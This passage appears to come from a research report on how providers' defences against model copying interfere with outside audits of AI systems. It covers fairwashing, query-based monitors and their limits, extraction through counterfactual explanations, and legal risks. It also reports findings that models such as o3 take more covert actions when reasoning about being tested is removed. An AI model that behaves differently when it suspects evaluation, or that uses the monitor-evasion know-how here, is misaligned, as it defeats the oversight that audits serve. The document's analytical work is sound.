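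They give a real example of a company adapting to an observer's queries, although it involved advertisements rather than a model's predictions. In 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public library. Meta then ran the same searches and removed the advertisements it found, so the regulators saw fewer scam advertisements than they would have if Meta had not known their search terms. A defence that alters answers for selected accounts would give a provider a convenient way to fairwash, although the defence is not fairwashing in itself.

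Auditors can look for alterations by comparing some of their answers with those that an ordinary account receives. If the provider changed m of n answers and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one change is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where q is the chance that the provider can't recognise a check query. With q at 1, checking 100 answers catches the two changes among 400 only 39% of the time. Hiding five points takes ten changes, and the same check would catch those 92% of the time. An anti-copying defence that altered 30% of the answers would be much easier to expose, since ten checks would reveal it 97% of the time.

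This comparison needs a second account that the provider doesn't suspect. It also needs answers that should be identical, so it suits a classifier better than a chatbot, whose wording varies anyway. Without a comparison account, detection depends heavily on what the API reveals. Goyal and colleagues also tested small classifiers whose provider sometimes returned the answer for a different, carefully chosen input. Their detector did no better than chance (AUC about 0.50) when it saw only yes-or-no answers. Raw scores raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and access to the internal layers added roughly another 0.11. A provider that withholds scores to deter copiers therefore also removes some of the evidence that could expose altered answers.

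### Hidden reasoning

An auditor doesn't need the chain of thought to measure a parity gap. Gao and colleagues turned reasoning off in the models that had it, and Vohra and Ravikiran did the same where the service allowed it. This kept the tests simple, but employers may use the same models with reasoning on. In a small exploratory test with reasoning on, Vohra and Ravikiran found that the slight advantage for Black names in their main ratings shrank.

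The reasoning matters when an auditor wants to know why a model gave an answer. Equal approval rates could mean the model ignores race, or that it has recognised the test and is being careful. The reasoning might show which, but without it Vohra and Ravikiran had to show each model its earlier request and ask what the request was for. The results depended on how they asked. With multiple-choice answers, models identified 70% of the disguised tests as fairness tests, but also 74% of control requests that contained no comparison between groups. When asked open questions about the disguised tests, they mentioned fairness 2% of the time.

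Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that a tester could not have run with ordinary access. Apollo, which tests advanced models for deception, worked with OpenAI to edit the reasoning of the o3 model. When they removed passages about the possibility of being in a test, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another set of cases, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who saw only the model's actions would have recorded the 13.2% rate and could not have discovered that it depended on these passages.

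Apollo Research earns its reputation by evaluating models, so it has an interest in arguing for more access, but the experiment supports its claim that the raw reasoning contains useful evidence. That evidence is incomplete. Apollo also cites a study of Claude Mythos Preview in which Anthropic found signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity in 6.5% of cases but in its written reasoning in only 0.8%, so a tester who read all the reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

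Reading a model's internal activity has limits too. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise when four open language models were lying. Detectors that read one internal layer averaged an AUC of 0.92 with 100 training examples, slightly better than the 0.90 for detectors with 3,000 examples and no internal access. But on kinds of lie absent from the training examples, even detectors with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67.

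## Documented obstacles to outside testing

There is little evidence of how defences against copying have affected audits in practice, beyond the possible effects calculated above. Researchers have reported suspended accounts, blocked requests and abandoned tests, but most of these cases involve rules against misuse or bots, or a provider that withdrew its model. The recorded effects of anti-copying measures are milder. Testers have gone without token probabilities or the model's reasoning, and a few researchers say they have avoided a model or lost access to it.

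### Suspended accounts

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest account of how AI companies treat outside testers. The 23 researchers compared the policies of seven companies and drew on their own experience. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, and Midjourney had done so most often.

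They described only one case in detail, to protect the other researchers' anonymity. The artist Reid Southen, one of the 23, had found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made accounts hard to replace, and suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars.

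The paper presents these suspensions as enforcement of rules against misuse, although it withholds so many details that a few may have had another cause. At the time, the terms of all four companies, and of Google and Meta, prohibited much of what safety testers do, such as jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards). Someone who presses a chatbot to write hate speech, to see whether it will, probably breaks these rules, while an auditor who sends ordinary applications to a hiring model does not.

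Suspended researchers often had little recourse. Of the seven companies, only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and the team found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

Longpre and colleagues also described how researchers adapt to the risk. Many wait for someone else to try a similar study, then imitate it. Others choose less dangerous topics, or share a flaw only with close contacts instead of publishing it. Most testing focused on Meta's Llama models, which researchers can download and run without an account, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. A company that readily suspends testers may therefore receive less scrutiny than one that doesn't.

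These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they can't show how common each reaction is. They also leave out researchers who were too worried to do such work, which would make deterrence look rarer than it is. On the other hand, the authors are testers themselves and were arguing for easier access.

The comparison dates from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2. Before it was published, OpenAI read a draft and extended its legal protection for security researchers to "model vulnerability research" and academic work on model safety, though the scope remained ambiguous. Anthropic and Meta reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith.

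### Failures with other causes

A platform's defences against bots can also stop an audit. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) used automated accounts to study TikTok's recommendations. TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards. In some countries, including Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit there. They suspected the cause was their proxy service, which had some servers outside the countries it indicated. The bans clearly harmed outside testing, but TikTok was fighting bots and had no reason to suspect anyone of copying a model.

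Misuse filters can leave gaps in a study even when the tester isn't seeking harmful content. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) examined whether the wording of a scientific paper affects the reviews that language models give it. Despite repeated attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 failed to produce valid records for 26 evaluations involving one of the papers, which was about jailbreaking. A misuse filter probably caused the failures, since the paper contains the kind of instructions that such filters are designed to detect, but the records don't establish this.

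Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* suggests that developers' software detect blocked requests and automatically resend them to the older Sonnet 4. This keeps a product running, but in an audit it would mix answers from two models, and the older model would answer mostly the sensitive questions. The page also suggests logging each block and reporting mistaken ones to Anthropic, which would suit an auditor better.

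Providers sometimes withdraw models that outsiders have tested. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) originally named fifteen hosted models, which its researchers tested between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the provider had withdrawn ten of them, so nobody can now repeat the study as designed.

An earlier version of the same study described models from DeepSeek and Zhipu as structurally inaccessible. The researchers withdrew that claim after realising that their software's time limit might have cut off models that reason at length before answering. They could not tell from their records whether the fault lay in the model, the provider's service or the testing software. Testers who suspect an anti-copying block face the same difficulty, because a refused connection or a missing answer rarely comes with a reason.

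A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which tested hosted models for bias using 36 names, found that the model served as gpt-4.1 had changed since 2025. The reason is unclear because the 2025 responses included no record of which model had produced them. Claude's results also shifted within five weeks. One repetition per model was too few to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation, and more repetitions would have required more queries.

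### Effects of measures against copying

The clearest documented obstacle is the lack of token probabilities, without which *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* could not run its main test on closed services. But a service may withhold these probabilities for reasons other than fear of extraction, such as cost.

Hidden reasoning also limited what researchers could record in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026). The auditor was a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which read the weights of networks that make clinical decisions, diagnosed their faults and wrote new weights to repair them. The interface showed the length of Claude's reasoning but not its text, so the researchers recorded only the final answers. They could check whether a diagnosis was right, but had no direct record of how Claude reached it.

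The study went ahead despite this, but the researchers met other obstacles unrelated to copying. They could not set the sampling options or choose a dated version of the model. A safety classifier could also stop a reply partway through, and the researchers logged every interruption.

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 caused a more public dispute. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the launch, reports that when Anthropic's classifiers flagged a request as distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered it and the user was notified. An auditor could use these notices to exclude the affected answers.

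A separate safeguard made Fable less effective at helping to develop advanced language models without notifying the user, for example by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic was trying to avoid speeding up rival developers, so the safeguard limited what customers could build rather than the copying of Fable's answers. But the system card, which describes the model and its safeguards, also presented the safeguard as a way to enforce the ban on developing competing models, which distillers break too.

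Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share would be higher within the affected organisations. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, Anthropic would have been weakening its answers to about three in ten of their requests.

The essay's author had spoken to many friends who did safety research, and almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard. The friends were extremely hesitant to use Fable, which is direct but informal evidence of deterrence. The episode was short because Anthropic made the safeguard visible by 11 June. A reader of the essay then reported that Anthropic had switched them to Opus 4.8 while they were checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader had found the quality of the work high and said they would not have noticed the switch without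 the notice.

In November, Shao, a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reported more serious restrictions. The Russian technology site iXBT covered his complaint in *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения* (2026). Shao said he had used an open model to generate training examples, while Claude sent out the tasks and analysed the results. He said Anthropic had moved him from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, ended his sessions and blocked work related to two methods of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

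The headline claims that Anthropic is blocking paying users on a large scale, but the article relies on Shao's account alone. Anthropic had not commented publicly when the article appeared. Shao was also training a model rather than auditing one. The case still matters to auditors because their software often works in a similar way, sending thousands of tasks to one model and using another to score the answers.

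Anthropic restricts editing of earlier parts of a conversation under a rule called "preserved thinking". According to its help page, the rule applies to all API accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to those created since 31 August 2026 on Opus 5.5 and three other models. Anthropic began with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there.

A university group that opens an account for a single audit therefore faces the restriction on all six models, while a long-standing customer faces it on only two. The restriction should not affect an audit made up of separate questions, but it could hinder a tester who wants to change one detail early in a long conversation and keep the rest fixed.

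Honest users can also be charged for blocked requests. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* acknowledges that a wrongly flagged customer may find these charges hard to accept, but neither KultureGeek nor Clubic identifies a research group that has paid them.

### Terms of service

Providers also restrict copying through their contracts with users. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) describes a usage policy that OpenAI announced in October and that took effect on 20 November. The table lists the policy's main prohibitions, and a clause from Anthropic's consumer terms quoted in the essay on Fable, alongside audit practices they might cover.

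| Source | What the term forbids | Audit practice it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Using its models to create training data, or to provide labels, scores, rankings or corrections, for an alternative model | Publishing a large file of the model's answers or grades, which others could train on |
| OpenAI | Obtaining protected reasoning through reverse engineering or by getting round safeguards | Checking whether the reasons a model gives match its hidden reasoning |
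| OpenAI | Giving third parties direct access to its models without prior permission | Comparing many models through one intermediary |
| Anthropic | Developing competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models" | Training a surrogate to study in place of the original, or a small model to score its answers |

An ordinary parity audit seems to comply with all of these, because the auditor only counts favourable answers and trains nothing. Publishing the data so that others can check the result creates a difficulty. OpenAI's policy also applies to people who commission prohibited work or act for someone else. It is unclear whether OpenAI would blame an auditor for a stranger's later use of a public file.

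The rule about intermediaries applies to the intermediary, but testers could still lose access if the intermediary fails to obtain permission. The study of AI reviewers, for example, used models through OpenRouter, which is one such service.

Anthropic's clause is ambiguous and might prohibit training any model, or only models that compete with Anthropic's services. The essay calls the clause "absurdly broad" and says Anthropic could use it to restrict any kind of AI research.

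Some terms of service also forbid automated data collection. This matters more for systems that have only a web page than for APIs, which are built to receive automated queries. An auditor who uses a script to submit thousands of applications through a lender's online form could break such a term without trying to copy the lender's model.

Providers have seldom enforced their bans on training competing models. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models at the research institute Ai2, recalls in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that open-source developers used to worry deeply about losing access over these bans. Before the recent Chinese cases, he knew of only one prominent instance in which a provider had restricted a company's accounts. Lax enforcement helps testers in practice, but the contract terms may still deter cautious universities.

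### Legal exposure in the United States

A provider can close the account of a tester who breaks its terms, and could in principle sue for breach of contract. American testers have also worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows lawsuits and prosecution for accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the access granted. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, quote an auditor who collected public data automatically and said the group's biggest barrier was "probably legal", naming this law.

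Two court decisions have reduced the risk. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers planned to test employment websites for discrimination by creating false profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal court declined to treat this breach as a crime under the CFAA. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court focused on whether a user had entered an off-limits part of the system rather than on whether the user's purpose was improper.

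In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) concludes that an ordinary breach of terms generally doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). If so, someone with a valid API account who sends a lending model 50,000 invented applicants is probably safe under that law, even if the contract forbids the test. But NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a chapter of a US government report, lists liability as one of three main risks of outside access and notes that the *Van Buren* ruling has not fully dispelled researchers' worries.

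Evading a provider's ban carries more legal risk than breaking its terms of service. Sokhansanj argues that using false accounts, misrepresented credentials or proxies to get round a ban could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to obtain protected records.

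If a provider closes an auditor's account by mistake and the auditor carries on under a false name, a contractual problem could become a possible case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). This also complicates the check for altered answers, which needs a second account that the provider doesn't suspect. An account that a colleague opens honestly before any ban would seem much safer than a false identity created after one.

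The other relevant law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Ordinary queries don't circumvent anything, but a tester who defeats a filter or extracts hidden reasoning is more exposed to liability. The provider would still have to identify the copyrighted work that the measure protects. That may be difficult because, as Sokhansanj points out, copyright protects AI-generated text only if a human has contributed enough to it. In 2023, petitioners requested an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress, who decides on such exemptions, denied it in October 2024.

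Extracting hidden reasoning might also support a trade-secret claim. In July 2026, Sokhansanj thought such claims were weak against distillers because any customer can get ordinary answers. He thought the case would be different if distillers could obtain the full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence of that. By September, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had reported that Moonshot used saved records to make Claude reproduce its full reasoning. If courts accepted a trade-secret claim on those facts, independent researchers testing the same weakness would have more reason to seek permission first.

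Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has advised prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which gives testers some reassurance. But the policy's definition of such research refers to testing for security flaws, which doesn't obviously include testing for a racial gap in loan approvals, and the policy doesn't prevent a company from suing. Longpre and colleagues mention that when the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

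### The providers' case and the missing evidence

Providers can reasonably answer most of these concerns. Anthropic says its false-positive rate is below 0.1%, and researchers have used commercial services to complete audits as large as Gao and colleagues' hiring study. Some companies also run research programmes that offer special access or free credits.

Some providers accept help from researchers who attack their systems. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses that independent researchers had found in its protection of hidden reasoning and, as Tom's Hardware noted, linked to their paper in its announcement. The researchers had done nearly what OpenAI's policy now forbids, which suggests that the company can distinguish testing from theft when testers come forward.

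Research programmes are less reassuring because the provider chooses who gets in. Longpre and colleagues found that programmes often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected, and reported a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees improved access to the company's programmes. Anthropic has since introduced stricter identity checks, which also cover its security research programmes.

Finished audits are a biased sample of attempted ones, since a team that loses its account in the first week rarely publishes a paper. Providers could correct for this by reporting how many research accounts they restrict, how many of those researchers appeal and how many regain access. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation, but gives no figure for mistakes. At 10,000 accounts a week, a 1% error rate would affect 100 honest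 customers a week, and nobody outside the company could tell whether any were auditors.

Outsiders could run part of the check by sending the same harmless audit from many honestly registered accounts. If 100 accounts met no restrictions, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of such accounts are restricted. Confirming a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 accounts, more than any research group is likely to have. If Anthropic's figure refers to requests rather than accounts, 3,000 independent requests without a block would be enough, and a single team could easily send that many. The result would apply only to the kind of audit tested.

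### The dispute over breadth

Critics of anti-distillation measures mostly accept that providers may act against fraudulent accounts, but they object to treating distillation itself as the offence. Lambert supports stopping Chinese laboratories that jailbreak or hack APIs, but wants people to call this abuse rather than distillation, because researchers and small companies use distillation constantly. Ai2, for example, trained its Olmo models partly on the outputs of closed models. Lambert also describes a developer who uses a GPT model to train a small tool for converting documents to text, then trains a new model on a large data set prepared with that tool. It is hard to say whether the final model is a distilled copy of GPT.

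Sokhansanj also wants policy to focus on false identities and ban evasion. He warns that new property rights in a model's outputs would protect AI companies from legitimate competition. He doubts that anyone knows how much distillation contributes to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges to DeepSeek than to Moonshot or MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest.

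The providers' main argument for broader protection is safety. OpenAI warns that a student model can learn skills useful for cyberattacks from harmless programming answers, without inheriting the original model's safeguards. This argument is serious whether or not the distiller used a false name, but it applies less clearly to a university group that trains a small model to grade answers about loan applications.

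Lambert worried most about legislation. By the time he wrote, a bill had left committee in Congress, and he feared that broad rules could make Chinese open models too risky for Americans to use, even without an explicit ban. He expected Western academics and smaller companies to lose most, since replacing those models would take at least six months. Independent testers would be among those affected. They can run an open model on their own computers, where they can see all its probabilities and have no account that could be suspended. Jiang used Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, in experiments on defences against copying, as did Liu and colleagues.

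## Whether a provider can tell a tester from a copier

A better defence might stop copiers and leave testers alone. A simple argument suggests that no such defence can exist:

1. Copying a model takes many queries.
2. Auditing a model takes many queries.
3. A copier's queries look like an auditor's.
4. So any defence that stops copying also stops auditing.

Claims 1 to 3 are each true of only some models. The conclusion also depends on the provider having only the queries as evidence, but the provider may also know who holds an account, who pays for it and which other accounts the same customer runs.

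### Where the numbers overlap

Copying a small classifier can take fewer queries than auditing it. Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions with an average of 41 queries, whereas the basic parity test needs 3,120. A cap of 1,000 queries per customer would prevent that test but still allow the copying.

Language models are different, at least for the largest campaigns. The table compares reported campaigns with the audits by Vohra and Ravikiran (about 8,100 queries per model) and by Gao and colleagues (144,144). Khilar's *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites the figures for the first, third and last campaigns from reports by Google and Anthropic.

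| Reported campaign | Queries | Multiple of the smaller audit | Multiple of the larger audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign reported by Google | Over 100,000 | 12 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek (alleged by Anthropic) | Over 150,000 | 19 | 1 |
| Relay of real customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 37 | 2 |
| Moonshot AI (alleged by Anthropic) | Over 3.4 million | 420 | 24 |
| MiniMax (alleged by Anthropic) | Over 13 million | 1,600 | 90 |
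| Largest campaign reported by Anthropic | Over 151 million | 18,600 | 1,050 |

A provider that could measure the total volume of a copying campaign would easily tell the largest campaigns from an audit. But the smallest are about the size of Gao and colleagues' study, so total volume can't distinguish every copier from a tester.

An auditor can send more queries per account than a copier does. The campaign of 151 million exchanges ran for three months through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 480 exchanges per account per day. An auditor who sends 144,144 queries from one account in a week averages about 20,600 a day, 43 times as many. The provider can therefore use volume to tell them apart only if it can work out which accounts belong together.

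Some copiers also need far fewer queries than these campaigns collected. Khilar trained small student models on maths problems with worked answers. A Qwen student with half a billion parameters gained 9.8 percentage points on a maths test from 100 examples and nothing more from 900. It already had the skill and was only learning how to present answers. A student that lacked the skill gained 7.5 points from 1,000 examples, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000. The answers came from existing data sets rather than a live commercial model, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but 10,000 queries is an ordinary size for an audit.

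### What a monitor can see in the queries

Khilar asked what a provider can learn if a copier has removed every other link between its accounts, such as shared payment details. Khilar developed the monitor on about a million user messages from WildChat, a public log of real ChatGPT conversations, then ran it once, without further changes, on 17 later weeks of the log. Khilar added a simulated campaign of 50 accounts to each of those weeks. Each campaign sent about 1,640 queries in total, so no account looked busier than a typical user.

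The monitor converts every query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and builds a topic profile for each account. It compares the profiles with traffic from the previous four weeks, so that an interest in a popular subject doesn't count as unusual. It then looks for a group of accounts that depart from normal traffic in the same direction. The group scores highly if its queries concentrate on a broad subject without being near-duplicates. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of normal weeks should reach, judging by past weeks.

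A copier can weaken this signal by mixing ordinary chat into every account, which makes each account differ less from normal. Khilar's improved version, "hollowed selection", uses only the direction of the difference, not its size. The table gives the share of weeks in which each version raised an alarm in the final test. GSM8K is a public set of school maths problems that developers often use to test models.

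| Traffic | Original monitor | Hollowed selection |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Copying with generated maths problems | 86% | 100% |
| The same, with half the queries ordinary chat | 0% | 57% |
| Copying with real users' prompts, chosen to avoid detection | 0% | 4% |
| Honest GSM8K test from ten accounts | 87% | 100% |
| Honest GSM8K test from three accounts | 88% | 34% |

The monitor catches simple copying spread over many accounts. Detectors that examine one account at a time missed almost all of it. But the monitor raises an alarm just as often for a customer who tests the model from ten accounts. Khilar writes that it "flags legitimate evaluation pipelines as readily as distillation".

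This happens because the monitor responds to an unusual concentration on one subject, whatever the purpose. In the development weeks, it caught campaigns of problems written by people 94% of the time and campaigns of generated problems 79% of the time, so Khilar was wrong to expect that it worked by recognising the generated problem sets that distillers use. Honest tests using MMLU, a benchmark that covers many subjects, set off the alarm in only 2% to 7% of weeks.

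There is also a mathematical limit on any monitor that sees only queries. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, some honest group sends queries with exactly the same pattern as a campaign's. Any rule that catches the campaign will catch that group equally often. If the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, its chance of catching the campaign is at most

α / π

With α at 1% and an honest lookalike in one week out of ten, the provider can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time. If the lookalike appears every other week, the maximum is 2%. A better detector can't raise this limit, because for a given α it depends only on how honest customers behave. To catch the campaign more often, the provider has to accept more false alarms or find other evidence.

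How closely a tester resembles a copier therefore depends on the test. The Frontier Model Forum's brief lists distillers' main targets as mathematical and scientific reasoning, programming and tool use, work with images, and general reasoning. Anyone measuring a model's ability in these areas must ask similar questions. An auditor who sends invented job applications is asking for something that interests distillers less. The monitor's score falls when queries are near-duplicates, which might protect an audit that sends the same CV under hundreds of names. This is speculation, because Khilar's honest testers were running benchmarks, not looking for bias.

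Copiers can disguise themselves as ordinary customers. One operation that Anthropic reported passed on almost 300,000 requests from real customers through 5,380 accounts, about six per account per day. If such a relay forwards requests unchanged, its queries may look like any other user's, in which case an honest tester would look more suspicious than the copier.

Khilar also simulated a more active check, in which the provider slows down a suspicious group at random times and watches whether its work moves to other accounts. The check caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged 82% to 98% of the honest teams whose software switched to a backup account when the first slowed down.

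The limits of these results mostly make a real provider's task look easier than it is. Copying accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each window, and Khilar found no usable detector once their share fell to 2.5% or below. WildChat also records consumer conversations, while API customers run many more automated jobs, so honest accounts that resemble copiers are probably more common among API customers.

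### Why a low average error rate says little about auditors

A provider's false-positive rate is an average over all its honest customers. If testers are a share s of those customers and the average rate is F, the rate for testers can be as high as

F / s

up to a maximum of 100%. Take Anthropic's figure of less than 0.1% and assume that it refers to accounts. If one honest account in 100 belongs to a tester, the provider could be wrongly flagging up to 10% of testers. If the share is one in 1,000, it could be flagging all of them without exceeding 0.1% overall.

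The real rate for testers may be far below these maximums, but the average can't show this. In Khilar's final test, hollowed selection raised false alarms in 1.9% of normal weeks and in every week with a ten-account benchmark test. If a provider published only the 1.9% figure, it would be accurate but would badly mislead testers who relied on it.

The same numbers affect how a provider should treat an alarm, because its reliability depends on how much more often the detector flags copiers than testers. Suppose five copying campaigns and 20 honest benchmark teams are active in a month. The detector flagged copiers and ten-account tests every time, so if every team used ten accounts, 20 of the 25 alarms would concern honest customers. It flagged three-account tests 34% of the time, so if every team used three accounts, it would flag about seven teams, and five of 12 alarms would be correct.

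Khilar recommends that providers treat an alarm as a reason for human review. A reviewer who sees only the same queries will face the same problem, so they need other evidence, most obviously links between accounts. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of the whole campaign, although this experiment assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and could set an ideal threshold.

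### Auditing a model by copying it first

An auditor can deliberately copy a model and then study the copy. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang compared the number of queries this takes with the number needed for random sampling. If ε is the error the auditor will accept in the parity gap, random sampling takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε². Copying a linear classifier with d features takes a number proportional to d ln(1/ε), under favourable assumptions about the data. For an error of one percentage point and ten features, these expressions come to 10,000 and 46. Both leave out constant factors, so the real numbers will differ, but copying may be the best way to audit a small model precisely.

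Yan and Zhang then asked whether the auditor has to finish the copy. Their method assumes that the auditor knows what family of models the provider uses and what the population looks like. The auditor tracks every model in the family that fits the answers so far and calculates each one's parity gap. Once the largest and smallest gaps differ by at most 2ε, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint.

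Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above a secret threshold. After a few queries, the auditor knows that the threshold lies between $40,000 and $50,000. If every threshold in that range would give a parity gap between four and six points, the auditor can report a gap of five points without finding the exact threshold, and be wrong by at most one point.

Yan and Zhang proved that, in the worst case, no deterministic method needs fewer queries than the best version of theirs. Finding the best next query takes too much computation to be practical, so they also designed a randomised method that comes close. With both methods, the auditor looks for queries that rule out enough of the possible models, as a careful copier does. *Audit Me If You Can*, by Hartmann and colleagues, also chooses each query based on earlier answers. Such methods reduce the number of queries in an audit,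 but probably make those queries look more suspicious.

### Asking only for comparisons

Ajarra and Basu regard Yan and Zhang's approach as a form of reconstruction that exposes the provider to copying. Their alternative changes what the auditor can ask. Instead of sending one applicant, the auditor sends one from each group, and the provider returns only the difference between the two decisions. With approval as 1 and refusal as 0, a pair of one man and one woman has three possible answers:

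- +1 if the model approves the man and refuses the woman
- −1 if it refuses the man and approves the woman
- 0 if it treats them alike

The average answer equals the parity gap, however the auditor pairs the applicants. If 1,000 pairs return +1 in 275 cases and −1 in 225, men have an advantage of 50 in 1,000, or five percentage points.

Ajarra and Basu's auditor, ALeBi, learns a "bias probe", a function that predicts the comparison for any pair, rather than only taking an average. It queries only pairs for which the remaining candidate functions give different predictions. The probe also helps locate the bias. In a data set about reoffending among American defendants, for instance, the racial disparity varied with the number of prior arrests.

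The number of comparisons this takes depends mainly on what Ajarra and Basu call the multi-star number. This is the size of the largest set of possible comparison functions that each differ from the true one on exactly one pair. The auditor can rule out each of these functions only by asking about the pair on which it differs, so an audit needs many comparisons when the set is large.

Any auditor provably needs a number of comparisons at least proportional to the smaller of the multi-star number and 1/ε, where ε is the share of pairs that the probe may get wrong. When the auditor wants high precision, ALeBi comes within a logarithmic factor of this minimum, although the gap can be larger at moderate precision. In at least one audit, learning the comparisons is provably strictly easier than reconstructing the model, but that result doesn't show that this holds in general.

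Ajarra and Basu also consider a copier who has a finite list of possible models and wants to choose at most B comparisons that will identify the right one, whichever it is. They show that deciding whether such a choice exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. This protects a model less than it might seem to, because the result only covers the worst case, and a copier doesn't need the shortest possible list of queries or an exact copy.

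They also measured what an audit reveals. Their measure is

log₂(models possible before the audit / models still possible after it)

An audit that narrows 1,000 candidate models to 20 leaks about 5.64 bits of information about the model's identity. Across the query budgets they tested, Ajarra and Basu report "substantially lower identity leakage" for ALeBi than for an audit that reconstructs the model. ALeBi was also accurate, and after 1,000 queries its estimates of the parity gap were generally much closer to the true value than those of the two simpler methods they compared it with. Reconstruction could still reach almost zero error when it found the exact model.

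However, this protection is incomplete, because an answer of +1 can only mean that the model approved the man and refused the woman, which reveals both decisions. In the example above, half the pairs return +1 or −1, which reveals 1,000 of the 2,000 individual decisions. A copier who finds one man whom the model approves can also learn the decision for any woman with one query, by pairing her with him. An answer of 0 means that the model approves her, and +1 means that it refuses her.

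Ajarra and Basu's protocol limits this trick by fixing the pairing method in advance, so the auditor can choose which pairs to ask about but can't build new ones based on an earlier answer. Ajarra and Basu impose this rule for statistical reasons, but a provider worried about copying would have to enforce it strictly.

The provider would also have to build a service that accepts one person from each group, runs the model on all of them and withholds the individual decisions. This makes most sense for a bank or an employer whose model has no public API. A company that already sells individual answers gains little from hiding them from auditors, since a copier can buy them. These comparisons also don't help a tester who wants to check calibration or search for fragile inputs.

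### Explanations that help copiers

Applicants have a stronger claim to information than most testers do, but giving it to them can also help copiers. A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant rejected by a model what would have changed the result. For example, a lender might say that it would have approved them if they had a higher income and less debt.

Each explanation shows a point on the other side of the model's dividing line, usually close to it. For a linear model, a single explanation can give away the whole line. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 1, in some convenient units, and the nearest point at which it would approve is an income of 3 and savings of 2. The shortest route to a straight line meets it at a right angle, so the step of (2, 1) gives the line's direction, and the line must be

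2 × income + savings = 8

The copier can now predict the decision for every other applicant. (This assumes that the lender measures distance in the ordinary straight-line way and returns the exact nearest point.)

*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) tested the idea on small neural networks that predicted income, reoffending and credit default. Copies made with 250 queries and one explanation per query reached a fidelity of about 90% or more. Copies made without explanations reached 71% to 89%, using 1,192 to 8,059 queries. These copies may not have been very well trained, because their fidelity on the reoffending data rose from 71% to 85% when the copier tried several network designs. Even so, the explanations clearly made copying possible with far fewer queries.

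The attack's queries don't depend on earlier answers, so the copier can send all 250 in one batch. Aïvodji and colleagues think it would be very difficult to tell these queries from regular users' queries. A provider could make the explanations vaguer, but the people it refuses would then know less about what to change. Returning several different explanations gives applicants more options, but in the same experiments it also let copiers make more accurate copies.

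### When the provider recognises the auditor

A provider that can recognise auditors could exempt them from its defences, but it could also fairwash more easily by giving them unusually fair answers. An auditor therefore has to be recognisable to get an exemption, even though it would be better off hidden if it wants the answers other users get.

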